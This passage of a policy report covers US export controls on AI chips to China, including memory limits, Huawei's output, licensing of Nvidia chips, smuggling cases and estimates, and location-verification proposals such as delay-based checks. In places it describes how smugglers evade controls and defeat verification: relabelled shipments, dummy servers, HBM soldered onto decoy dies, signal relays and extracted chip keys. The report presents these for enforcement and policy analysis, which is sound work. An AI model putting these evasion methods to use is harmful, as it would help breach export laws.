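and requires a licence for China above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A stack of HBM2E, a type from around 2020, delivers about 460 gigabytes a second from roughly 110 square millimetres, which gives 4.2. The limit therefore covers even quite old HBM. In January 2025 BIS also tightened controls on equipment for Chinese memory plants, because its earlier definition of advanced DRAM had missed some of the plants it was meant to cover.

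Chinese companies expected the HBM controls and stockpiled memory. In an April 2025 article on Huawei's CloudMatrix system, SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had accumulated 13 million stacks, with Samsung as the largest supplier. That would be enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs, which use eight stacks each. The article also described a way around the ban. The rule treats memory already packaged with a processor as part of that processor, so traders attached HBM to cheap logic dies with weak solder, shipped the packages to China and had the memory removed there.

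TechInsights found an older type of HBM from Samsung and SK hynix in the 910C. The House Select Committee on China (2025) concluded that Huawei's flagship chip seemed to have been made in Taiwan and South Korea rather than China. This is a fair description of the samples, though SMIC also makes dies for the 910C.

China's own HBM is still well behind. SemiAnalysis expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 910Cs. Huawei announced in September 2025 that its 2026 processors would use HBM of its own design. The first, the Ascend 950PR, was to have a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second, less than half the H100's. CXMT's 9% share of the ordinary DRAM market gives it money and experience, but stacking dies into HBM without ruining some of them takes a separate skill.

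The three big memory producers, SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, had confirmed a worldwide memory shortage by January, according to the House Select Committee on China (2026). The shortage has probably made the controls easier for them to bear, because they can sell their HBM elsewhere. It also helps CXMT, which can charge more for its ordinary DRAM and spend the profits on HBM.

### Huawei's output and what limits it

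Estimates of how many Ascend processors Huawei makes differ by a factor of four. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year. SemiAnalysis later put the figure at 805,000. Bloomberg has reported Huawei's production plans for 2026, but actual output may differ.

| Source | Year | Ascend processors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SemiAnalysis | 2024 | 507,000, mostly 910Bs |
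| Kessler | 2025 | At most 200,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 2025 | 805,000, of which 653,000 are 910Cs |
| Huawei's plan, reported by Bloomberg | 2026 | About 600,000 910Cs, and up to 1.6 million dies for all models |

The two figures for 2025 would conflict less if Kessler was counting only processors with dies made in China, because SemiAnalysis also counts those with TSMC dies.

SemiAnalysis argues that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the bottleneck. SMIC uses a fairly small part of its advanced capacity for Ascend dies, since phone processors are better business, and it could quickly shift more capacity to AI. Huawei may also find a second Chinese foundry, as Hua Hong is reportedly in line to take over some of SMIC's work on Huawei's AI chips, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. There is no comparable reserve of Chinese HBM.

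Kessler's low estimate suggests that logic dies matter more, and so do SMIC's poor yields. If only 40% of SMIC's AI processors work, Huawei gets far fewer working chips from shifting phone-chip capacity to AI processors than the wafer count suggests.

Both sides may be right about different years. SemiAnalysis's figures imply that Huawei used about 2 million dies in 2024 and 2025, counting two for each 910C and one for each of the other chips. Huawei reportedly received 2.9 million dies from TSMC, so a shortage of logic dies can't have been the main limit in those years unless it lost many in packaging. Logic dies should become scarcer as that stock runs out. But if CXMT can make only 2 million HBM stacks a year, memory will be the tighter limit once the foreign HBM is gone, even if SMIC's yields stay poor.

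Either way, Huawei is far behind Nvidia. McGuire estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's 2026 output would provide about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's. He supports strict export controls, but Huawei would still be far behind even if his estimate were several times too low.

### Requiring security features in new chips

The foundry rules depend on a handful of companies refusing certain orders. Governments could use the same companies to put security features into AI chips, by forbidding them to make chips without, for example, a way to verify location or measure use. Governments would then have to supervise TSMC, Samsung, Intel and a few packaging firms instead of thousands of data centres. The United States could probably impose this requirement through the foreign direct product rule, although it would work much better with Taiwan's help. The requirement would cover almost every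 advanced AI chip made outside China, but the Chinese foundry SMIC would have no reason to comply.

A foundry can't easily tell whether a security feature works, for the same reason that it can't easily tell how fast a chip will be. Parts of the feature may also be in software that the designer adds later. It would be more practical for a government laboratory to examine Nvidia's design and for TSMC to check that the file it receives is identical to the approved one. The packaging company, which already tests every chip, could confirm that each has a working secret key. All of this would be slow if it required new circuits, because major changes to a chip's design and manufacture typically take two to three years, according to CSIS.

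The requirement would not affect chips that already exist. If the world's stock of AI computing power doubles every year, older chips will still provide a quarter of it two years after the requirement starts and an eighth after three. Even that small share would be a lot of chips, and about 29,000 H100s are enough to reach the American compute thresholds in 100 days. Similarly, TSMC could stop deliveries to Sophgo as soon as it learned about the diversion, but Huawei went on building processors with the dies it already had.

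## Chip export licences and smuggling to China

Huawei's shortage of dies and memory gives Chinese AI developers a strong reason to buy from Nvidia. Since October 2022, US rules have limited which Nvidia chips they may buy, and BIS has changed the limits several times. Chips above the limits have reached China anyway, mostly through companies in other countries.

### How the limits moved

Under the first test, in October 2022, a chip needed a licence for China if its speed multiplied by the bit length reached 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's leading chip at the time, the A100, met both conditions. BIS included the second condition because a large training run spreads a model over many chips, which constantly have to swap results.

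A chip needed an export licence only if both its calculation speed and its data-exchange speed were above set limits, so Nvidia sold China chips with slower links, first the A800 and then the H800. They did AI calculations as fast as the A100 and H100 but exchanged data with other chips at only 400 gigabytes a second. Good engineers could work around the slower links. DeepSeek, for example, trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s and wrote its own communication software for them.

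In October 2023 BIS dropped the link speed from the test, so a TPP of 4,800 was now enough to require a licence. BIS also set up a lower tier, for which exporters at least had to notify it in advance. That tier began at a TPP of 2,400 with a performance density of 1.6 per square millimetre, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Nvidia designed the H20 to fit just below these limits. It performs 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and its die measures 814 square millimetres:

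TPP = 148 × 16 = 2,368

performance density = 2,368 / 814 ≈ 2.9

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Sales to China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A800 | About 5,000 | 400 | 2,000 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
| H200 | About 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
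| B200 (Blackwell) | About 36,000 | 1,800 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

### The conditions for selling H200s

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to JD Supra. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, and its total processing performance (TPP) is nearly seven times the H20's.

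The policy took effect on 15 January 2026 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, the rule replaced the presumption of denial with a case-by-case review. The TPP limit is just high enough for AMD's MI325X, which scores about 20,900. The chips must already have been on sale in the United States, and the exporter has to certify or show that:

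- China's share of the product, measured in total TPP, is no more than half of what customers in the United States have received since its launch.
- The sale won't delay any American order for the exporter's advanced chips or use foundry capacity that would otherwise serve American users.
- No military, intelligence or weapons programme will use the chips, either directly or by renting them.
- The buyer has physical security and screens its customers. The exporter must also give BIS a list of intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
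- A buyer that rents out the chips won't transfer the weights of models trained on them to anyone the application doesn't name, unless BIS agrees.
- An independent American laboratory will check every shipment in the United States, at least by sampling, to confirm the chips' specifications.

The easier policy covers only exports from the United States. Covington (2026) notes that BIS still presumes denial for shipments from other countries, so an H200 made in Taiwan has to pass through the United States first to qualify. BIS also presumes denial when a Chinese company wants the chips for a data centre outside China. A company in Beijing may therefore find it easier to get H200s for use in China than for its subsidiary in Malaysia.

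The 50% cap is generous. If American customers had received a million H200s, China could receive 500,000. The condition on model weights is unusual because it applies to what the buyer makes with the chips. But it covers only who receives a model, and the rule does not address whether the buyer has tested the model for dangerous abilities. The exporter also has to rely on the buyer for much of the information in its certification.

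### What China actually bought

China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the licence requirement of April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Epoch counts these as about 220,000 "H100-equivalents", meaning they had as much computing power as that many H100s. An H20 has roughly 15% of an H100's speed, so China probably imported around 1.5 million chips. The US government lifted the restriction in July 2025, but China then imposed its own restrictions on H20 imports.

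China was also reluctant to buy the H200. On the day BIS issued the new rule, a headline in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) cited David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, as saying that China was "rejecting" the chip. Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s and tells investors not to expect any revenue from China. Eastland reports that Nvidia still made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026. Nvidia doesn't seem to have published how many H200s it delivered before it stopped.

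### How chips get diverted

Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips to server makers, which sell to cloud companies and resellers around the world. Smugglers can get restricted chips into China through a third-country buyer that looks like an ordinary customer. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes two main routes. In one, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company, buy large volumes of chips directly from server makers or chipmakers, and send some of them to China.

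The cloud company is much harder to recognise, because it has data centres, staff and perhaps some genuine customers. Methods at the border can be very simple, such as relabelling shipments as tea or toys, which Chinese sellers described to reporters. Selling the chips inside China is legal, so dealers can advertise openly. Epoch says resale prices can be one and a half to two times the manufacturer's.

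CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* argues that officials underestimate evasion because they don't consider how smugglers combine tactics. It proposes that the government certify chip distributors and require them to use approved shipping companies.

### Estimating how many chips reached China

CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds of restricted AI chips, or perhaps a few thousand, into China that year. Its median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The 2024 estimate came from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders, to produce a range of totals. CNAS based the inputs on press reports where it could. It also found 132 listings for restricted chips on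 three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s if the sellers were telling the truth.

Epoch AI's newer estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Epoch estimated the total in two ways and combined the results. One starts from known cases of diversion:

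smuggled chips = chips in alleged cases × share that reached China / share of smuggling that comes to light

The alleged cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. If half of these reached China and a quarter of all smuggling is detected, the total smuggled to China is 564,000, close to Epoch's median of 530,000 for this method. The total rises to 1.4 million if only a tenth is detected and falls to 176,000 if four-fifths is. Nobody knows the real detection rate. Epoch chose a median of about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

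The other method multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers. For 2024, Epoch assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. This method gives a median of 700,000 for the two years.

| H100-equivalents, median and 90% interval | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
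| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | No estimate | No estimate |
| ChinaTalk | Used the CNAS figure | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The estimates agree fairly well, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch modelled its count of dealers on CNAS's. CSIS separately claims that over a million downgraded Nvidia chips reached China "through gray markets", but that figure may include H20s that Nvidia sold legally.

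Two cases, the Super Micro servers and Megaspeed, make up nearly 90% of the computing power in Epoch's list of alleged diversions. Epoch allows that Megaspeed may have diverted nothing.

### The $2.5 billion server case

On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against three people linked to the American server maker Super Micro. They were its co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a manager in Taiwan named Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, and a contractor, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. Super Micro isn't a defendant and says it cooperated with investigators, as Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters.

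Prosecutors say that the three worked with a company in Southeast Asia that ordered servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. The conspirators allegedly had the servers repackaged and sent to China in unmarked boxes, according to The Washington Times (2026). The $2.5 billion figure covers everything the company bought in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that about $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, according to Converge Digest. According to the indictment, most of the servers the company ordered for the defendants ended up in China, but it gives no total.

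The defendants allegedly used thousands of dummy servers to mislead inspectors. UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case* reports that someone used a hair dryer to attach serial numbers to them. In December 2025 a Commerce Department officer came to inspect servers that were supposedly in storage. According to the indictment, the servers were already in China, and Sun had helped set up dummies in their place and lied to the officer.

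The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. His plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it doesn't establish the full $2.5 billion figure or what the other two did. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's (2026) *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Chang hasn't appeared in court.

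### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that runs data centres in Southeast Asia. Epoch AI cites a news investigation which found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to 86,000 processors at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 might be in China, but some could have been in boxes or at a site Nvidia hadn't visited.

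The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked for sales records in May 2025. IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* reports that Nvidia staff visited Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and found nothing to confirm the suspicions, although some equipment was still in boxes. Megaspeed then blocked some inspections. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, stopped shipments and put Megaspeed on Nvidia's no-sale list in June 2025.

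Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, nevertheless said in a Bloomberg interview that November that his company had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. Senators confronted him with the interview when he testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He replied that Nvidia hadn't believed at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. He also said he learned of the no-sale decision some time after Teter made it, but couldn't remember when.

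Huang acknowledged at the hearing that servers with Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China, and blamed "our customers' customers' customer". He said that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed but was still investigating. He also said that Nvidia got the impression during the inspections that "they didn't want us to look at all the boxes", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*. Alice Huang held a controlling stake in Megaspeed until August 2025.

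The Justice Department now leads the investigation. A person familiar with the matter told NPR that the department has subpoenaed Nvidia but doesn't see the company as a target (KIOS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026). Prosecutors seem not to have charged Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited reports that Megaspeed's chips had turned up in Shanghai, but no court has assessed those reports.

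BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. Nvidia's decision didn't bind other sellers of its chips during that time. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that other agencies had wanted the listing for months but "Commerce has the pen", according to CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal*. BIS can list a company without a conviction, so a lack of proof alone doesn't easily explain the delay.

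### What BIS has to work with

When CNAS wrote its 2025 paper, BIS had a total budget of $191 million and spent about $55 million of it on enforcement. At the $50,000 per chip that one buyer in China reportedly paid, $55 million would buy 1,100 H100s. Megaspeed's Nvidia imports were worth more than 80 times BIS's enforcement spending. CNAS estimated that the smugglers in three reported cases had probably made a combined profit of $140 million.

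BIS has few officers who can inspect a warehouse in Malaysia. As recently as 2024, it reportedly had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Even a much larger staff would struggle, because exporters don't have to tell BIS each time a chip changes hands abroad. CNAS suggests requiring them to do so. It also recommends paying whistleblowers a share of the fines, which could be a cheap way to find cases, since schemes of this size involve many people. The White House requested $313 million for BIS for fiscal 2026, an increase that CNAS supported and thought would probably pay for itself in fines.

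Nvidia and Congress also want to use software that reports where chips are, which would help BIS decide where to send its inspectors.

### The AI Overwatch Act

The AI Overwatch Act began as a way for Congress to review individual licences. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42 to 2 in January 2026 required the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip exports to China. Kasanmascheff explains that Congress could then block the licence with a joint resolution. This would rarely stop a determined president, who could veto the resolution.

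Negotiators have agreed to put a stricter version in the defence bill. According to Eastland, this version aims to block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. If the president signs the bill at the end of December, the ban would last until at least mid-2028. H200s are less advanced than Blackwells, so BIS could apparently keep licensing them case by case. The White House also added provisions to the act on Chinese companies that rent chips in overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

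A congressional ban on exporting Blackwells to China may change little at first, because Trump already says that China shouldn't have them. Its main effect would be to stop him from allowing the exports later. BIS relaxed its policy on H200s through a rule that took effect immediately, without public consultation, and it could do the same for Blackwells unless Congress forbids it.

### Whether sales keep China dependent

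Supporters of chip sales to China argue that the sales keep the country dependent on American technology. AI developers write their software for the chips they have, and Nvidia's programming tools are designed for its own chips. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has to adapt its software to Huawei's processors, which gives Huawei revenue and experienced users. BIS gave a similar reason for the H200 rule when its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

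In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts, and he fears the same result for chips. He points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

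Huawei's growth is evidence that Chinese customers will switch suppliers when they have to. But Beijing restricted the H20 after Washington had allowed it, and was reluctant to accept the H200. The Chinese government seems determined to build its own chip industry whether or not Nvidia is allowed to sell there, so American sales may do little to prevent it. The satellite comparison is also imperfect, because European companies could build satellites without American parts fairly soon, while a company outside China that wants to make a competitive AI chip still needs a foundry that uses many American tools.

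Opponents of sales argue that the sales supply China's leading AI developers, and the evidence for this is stronger. CNAS examined 22 notable models that were developed entirely in China by 2025 and whose hardware was known, and only two were trained on Chinese chips. DeepSeek-V3 is an especially clear case, because DeepSeek trained it on chips designed to comply with the 2022 rule. The prices buyers pay smugglers also suggest that Huawei's processors are a poor substitute for the chips they smuggle.

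Supporters of sales can reply that these facts prove their point, since China's developers still depend on Nvidia. But this dependence gives the United States leverage only if it is willing to stop selling, and the chips already delivered will keep working for years.

Sales to China may also leave fewer chips for American companies. CNAS (2026) reported in May that companies trying to expand their computing power consistently named chip manufacturing capacity as the bottleneck. The H200 rule's condition on foundry capacity is meant to protect the American supply, but an exporter can hardly prove what TSMC would otherwise have made.

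The evidence favours withholding the most powerful chips if the aim is to slow China's AI developers. The evidence for withholding chips like the H20, which Huawei can more easily replace, is weaker. CSIS argues that the controls delay China rather than stop it. It cites DeepSeek, which it says built competitive models with a mix of chips from before the ban, later imports and smuggled hardware.

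## Checking where chips are: the Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tracking software

An official who wants to know whether 10,000 chips are still in a Malaysian data centre currently has to send someone to count them or trust the owner's paperwork. Location verification could do part of this work over the internet by checking that a chip is where its owner says it is. The Chip Security Act would require some kind of check for AI chips sent abroad, and Nvidia announced in November 2026 that it would make some foreign customers run its tracking software.

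### How a reply time limits distance

The most developed method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. It uses the secret key that a chip already has for remote attestation, and a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark:

1. The landmark sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the signature.
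3. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives, and checks the signature to make sure that it came from the right chip.
4. It converts the round-trip time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal has to travel both ways:

greatest distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time / 2

If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 3 milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 km, a range that includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia. A reply from Shenzhen, some 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. Even over a perfectly straight radio link, where signals travel at about 300 km per millisecond, it would take more than 17.

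The formula gives only the chip's maximum distance. Cables bend and routers add delay, so even when nobody tampers with the reply, a chip nearly always looks farther away than it is, by 100 km for every extra millisecond. The owner can also delay the reply on purpose, but can't make it arrive faster than the signal can travel. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one reveals very little. A rule based on this method has to require fast replies, because a smuggler would delay or withhold any reply that showed the chip was in Shenzhen.

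The reply time needed to rule out a country depends on how far the landmark is from it. Hanoi is about 150 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a reply within 1.5 milliseconds to rule out China. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, also warn that an operator with private fibre and fast connections can cut the reply time and make a chip seem to be somewhere else. For example, if officials in Singapore accepted replies of up to 30 milliseconds because many honest customers have slow connections, a chip in Shenzhen with a very direct line could pass. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a dense network of landmarks near the countries where diversion is most likely. The landmarks also need protection, since an attacker who controls one can report any reply time.

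### Decoys and stolen keys

An operator could use a small computer in Singapore to relay each number to a chip in Shenzhen, but the round trip would still take at least 26 milliseconds.

The delay disappears if the operator extracts the chip's secret key, because the small computer in Singapore can sign the numbers itself while the chip works in Shenzhen. The landmark then receives a valid signature on time. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, name laboratory tools that might recover the key, such as focused ion beams, which cut into a chip's circuits, and laser scanning microscopes.

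Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler with 10,000 chips would have to repeat the attack 10,000 times without ruining expensive hardware. That would probably deter an ordinary dealer, but a state laboratory might look for a flaw it could exploit on every chip of a given model. The TEE.fail attack also showed that breaking attestation can be cheap.

### Tests on real chips

Engineers have already made the basic method work on Nvidia's H100, in a prototype that Avellar and Grunewald call rudimentary. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the demonstration used servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial service. This suggests that a government or chipmaker could rent landmark servers instead of building them. The prototype is good evidence that the H100's existing features are enough for the basic method, but not that the method can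 withstand a capable smuggler.

Tee and Happel tried to do without the key. Chips of the same model differ slightly because manufacturing is not perfectly uniform, and Tee and Happel's program turns these differences into a fingerprint. Many parts of the chip race to add one to a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip. The verifier chooses a number, called a seed, that changes the details of the race. The manufacturer would record each chip's results for many seeds before selling it, and a landmark would later send one of those seeds and compare the chip's result with the record.

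Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200s and ran the program ten times per seed on each chip, using two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. For each chip and seed, they used eight runs as the record and tried to match the other two to the right chip. A single run matched the right chip 98.8% of the time. When they took the better match of two runs, they identified every chip correctly, with a 95% confidence interval from 98.5% to 100%. The data can't exclude an error rate of 1.5%, which would mean 1,500 mistakes per 100,000 chips checked. The error rate could also rise with more chips to tell apart. They haven't yet established whether a fingerprint survives transport, ageing and changes in temperature.

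The run time is a bigger problem for checking location. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and a signal travels from Singapore to Shenzhen and back in 26 milliseconds, less than 1% of that time. An operator who made the program run 1% faster, perhaps by overclocking the chip, could make up for the signal's entire travel time. Tee and Happel recognise that optimising the program could give an adversary such a margin. The fingerprint can't replace the key until the run time is much shorter and very predictable.

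*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes software for a customer who rents a GPU and doesn't trust the provider. The software measures how long each part of the GPU takes to reach different regions of memory, which gives a fingerprint and shows the type of chip. It combines these measurements with reply times over the public internet in one certificate.

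In the first location test, a rented machine in Sofia exchanged signals with 30 public reference points. The tightest bound was a circle with a radius of 3,168 km. The paper reports that the test rejected 9 of 11 false locations, but its table lists only ten, so the correct figure seems to be 9 of 10. The test ruled out Singapore, Tokyo and New York, among others, and wrongly accepted Reykjavik.

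They got much better results with RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices. Of the 169 devices that got a reply from a rented B200, one reported a physically impossible time, probably because its registered position was wrong, so the researchers discarded it. Using the others, they placed the B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre and rejected all 11 false locations. The nearest device got its reply in 0.79 milliseconds, so by the formula above it was at most 79 km from the chip. They could place an older V100, which had fewer devices nearby, only within 270 km of its declared site.

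The improvement came from more and closer landmarks, which supports the advice to build a dense network. But the researchers made up the false locations, and no provider was actively trying to deceive them. In the B200 test, they also timed a reply from the server's network port rather than from the GPU, so a dishonest provider might answer the network test in one place and run the GPU test in another. Alpay and Alpay argue that the fingerprint links the two tests, but a full scan of the B200 takes about 2.5 seconds, which would leave plenty of time to relay the result. They fairly limit their claim to cooperative hosts.

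### Inspections, records and satellite positioning

Delay-based checks are cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of less than $1 million to develop the chip's new firmware (its built-in software) and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks, which are 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each a year. At the high end, the landmarks would cost $125 a year per chip if the network covers 100,000 chips, and $12.50 if it covers a million.

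On-site inspections cost much more, but an inspector can look into boxes and check chips that have never been online. Dummy servers can still fool an inspector, and in the Super Micro case one defendant allegedly made the deception more convincing by posing as an assistant from the local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check people's credentials, look for tampered labels and confirm that the equipment runs. A powered-on chip could also prove its identity with its key, which is much harder to fake than a sticker.

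Video inspections don't require travel, but an operator might use AI to generate a false feed. The inspector can make this harder by giving unexpected instructions, such as asking staff to hold up a code or open a particular rack. Checking invoices, shipping documents and inventory records is even cheaper, but documents are easy to forge, so this mostly catches careless or unsophisticated smugglers.

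BIS could also pick chips at random and ask their owners to send them to a nearby American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. A small sample is enough to expose a large diversion:

chance of picking at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − share missing)^(chips requested)

If 10% of a company's chips are missing, a request for 30 chips chosen at random has a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip. A smuggler could still meet the deadline by flying the chip back, since a flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes about four hours. But the smuggler would have to remove the right chip from a working server in China and get it through customs every time. Embassies would also need secure storage and trained staff.

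Satellite positioning is poorly suited to locating chips in a data centre because its signals are too weak to get through the walls. An antenna on the roof would show only its own location, and a transmitter can imitate the satellites' signals.

| Method | Cost | Coverage | Time to deploy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delay-based checks | Under $1 million once, then $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year | Every suitable chip that is installed and online | About six months to a year |
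| On-site inspections | High for each visit | A sample, including chips in storage | Already in use, but short of staff |
| Video inspections | Moderate | A sample of racks | About a year |
| Document and inventory checks | Low | Recorded sales and deliveries | About a year for a regular programme |
| Random return requests | Shipping, storage and trained staff | A sample of registered chips | About a year, including a register of chips |
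| Satellite positioning | New receivers and antennas | Poor indoors | Probably years if built into chips |

Avellar and Grunewald suggest combining the methods. Delay-based checks would run all the time, and a chip that failed to respond would prompt a video call or a visit. This makes sense for BIS, which could send its few inspectors where something looks wrong.

### What the Chip Security Act requires

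The Chip Security Act has become more flexible since its introduction. The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have required location verification on every covered chip within 180 days. By July 2025 a new draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), also accepted site audits and certifications from American companies. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed the bill in March 2026, the same month prosecutors unsealed the Super Micro charges. John Moolenaar cited those charges in support of it, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

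The Senate included the Act in its version of the defence bill. The Korea Times reported in November that the Trump administration had discussed the chip measures with lawmakers but not endorsed them. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the negotiators' version will require a "location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

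The most recent detailed text is an amendment that Representative Bill Huizenga, the bill's House sponsor, submitted on 28 June 2026. The final duties may be similar, since the negotiators reportedly changed little. The amendment would require the Commerce Department to:

- study the available mechanisms and report to Congress within 210 days,
- propose rules within 270 days, and
- within a year, require every covered chip that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country to have a mechanism for reliably checking whether it has gone illegally to a "destination of concern".

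If the president signed the bill at the end of December and these deadlines survived, the report would be due in late July 2027, the proposed rules in late September and the requirement at the end of that year. Destinations of concern are countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, and any others the Commerce Department adds.

Exporters could satisfy the requirement with delay-based checks, regular site audits, or regular attestations from an American company that it still controls all its chips. The department could also accept other mechanisms and set different requirements for different regions and companies. Microsoft, for example, might only have to certify the chips in its own data centres abroad, while a little-known reseller in Malaysia might have to let a landmark check every chip.

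The text also limits what the Act requires. It does not direct the department to demand:

- a "kill switch" for disabling a chip remotely, or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area,
- location verification that needs physical changes to the chip,
- anything from foundries that don't also design the chips, or
- any mechanism for chips in the United States or chips not meant for AI data centres.

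These clauses clarify only that this Act doesn't order the department to require such features. They don't forbid the features, so a later law or an export licence could still require them.

Chips already abroad seem to be exempt from the requirements until someone re-exports or transfers them. Smugglers are unlikely to apply for permission to do that, so the hundreds of thousands of chips that have probably already reached China would stay untracked. The department could also waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if its other export powers couldn't deal with competition from foreign chips. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed numerical justification.

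The department would also have few people to do this work. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), which covers the committee's version, estimated that BIS would need ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. It expected the bill to lead to penalties for very few additional people. Ten employees can write rules and process licences, but they can't also investigate thousands of chips that fail to report their location, so exporters or private auditors would have to do most of the checking.

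### What Fleet Intelligence measures

Nvidia has started to introduce location checks before the law requires them. Its Fleet Intelligence software, which it presented in 2025 and made generally available in May 2026, is mainly a tool for running a data centre. The customer installs a small open-source program on each server, and the program sends data from the chips to Nvidia's cloud service. Jacobs's *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* describes a dashboard that shows the operator each chip's location, temperature, power use, workload and faults. The program can't switch a chip off or change how it works.

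Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) cites a December 2025 Reuters report that Nvidia's technology could estimate which country a chip was in from how long it took to communicate with Nvidia's servers. This is the delay-based method described above, with Nvidia's servers as the landmarks.

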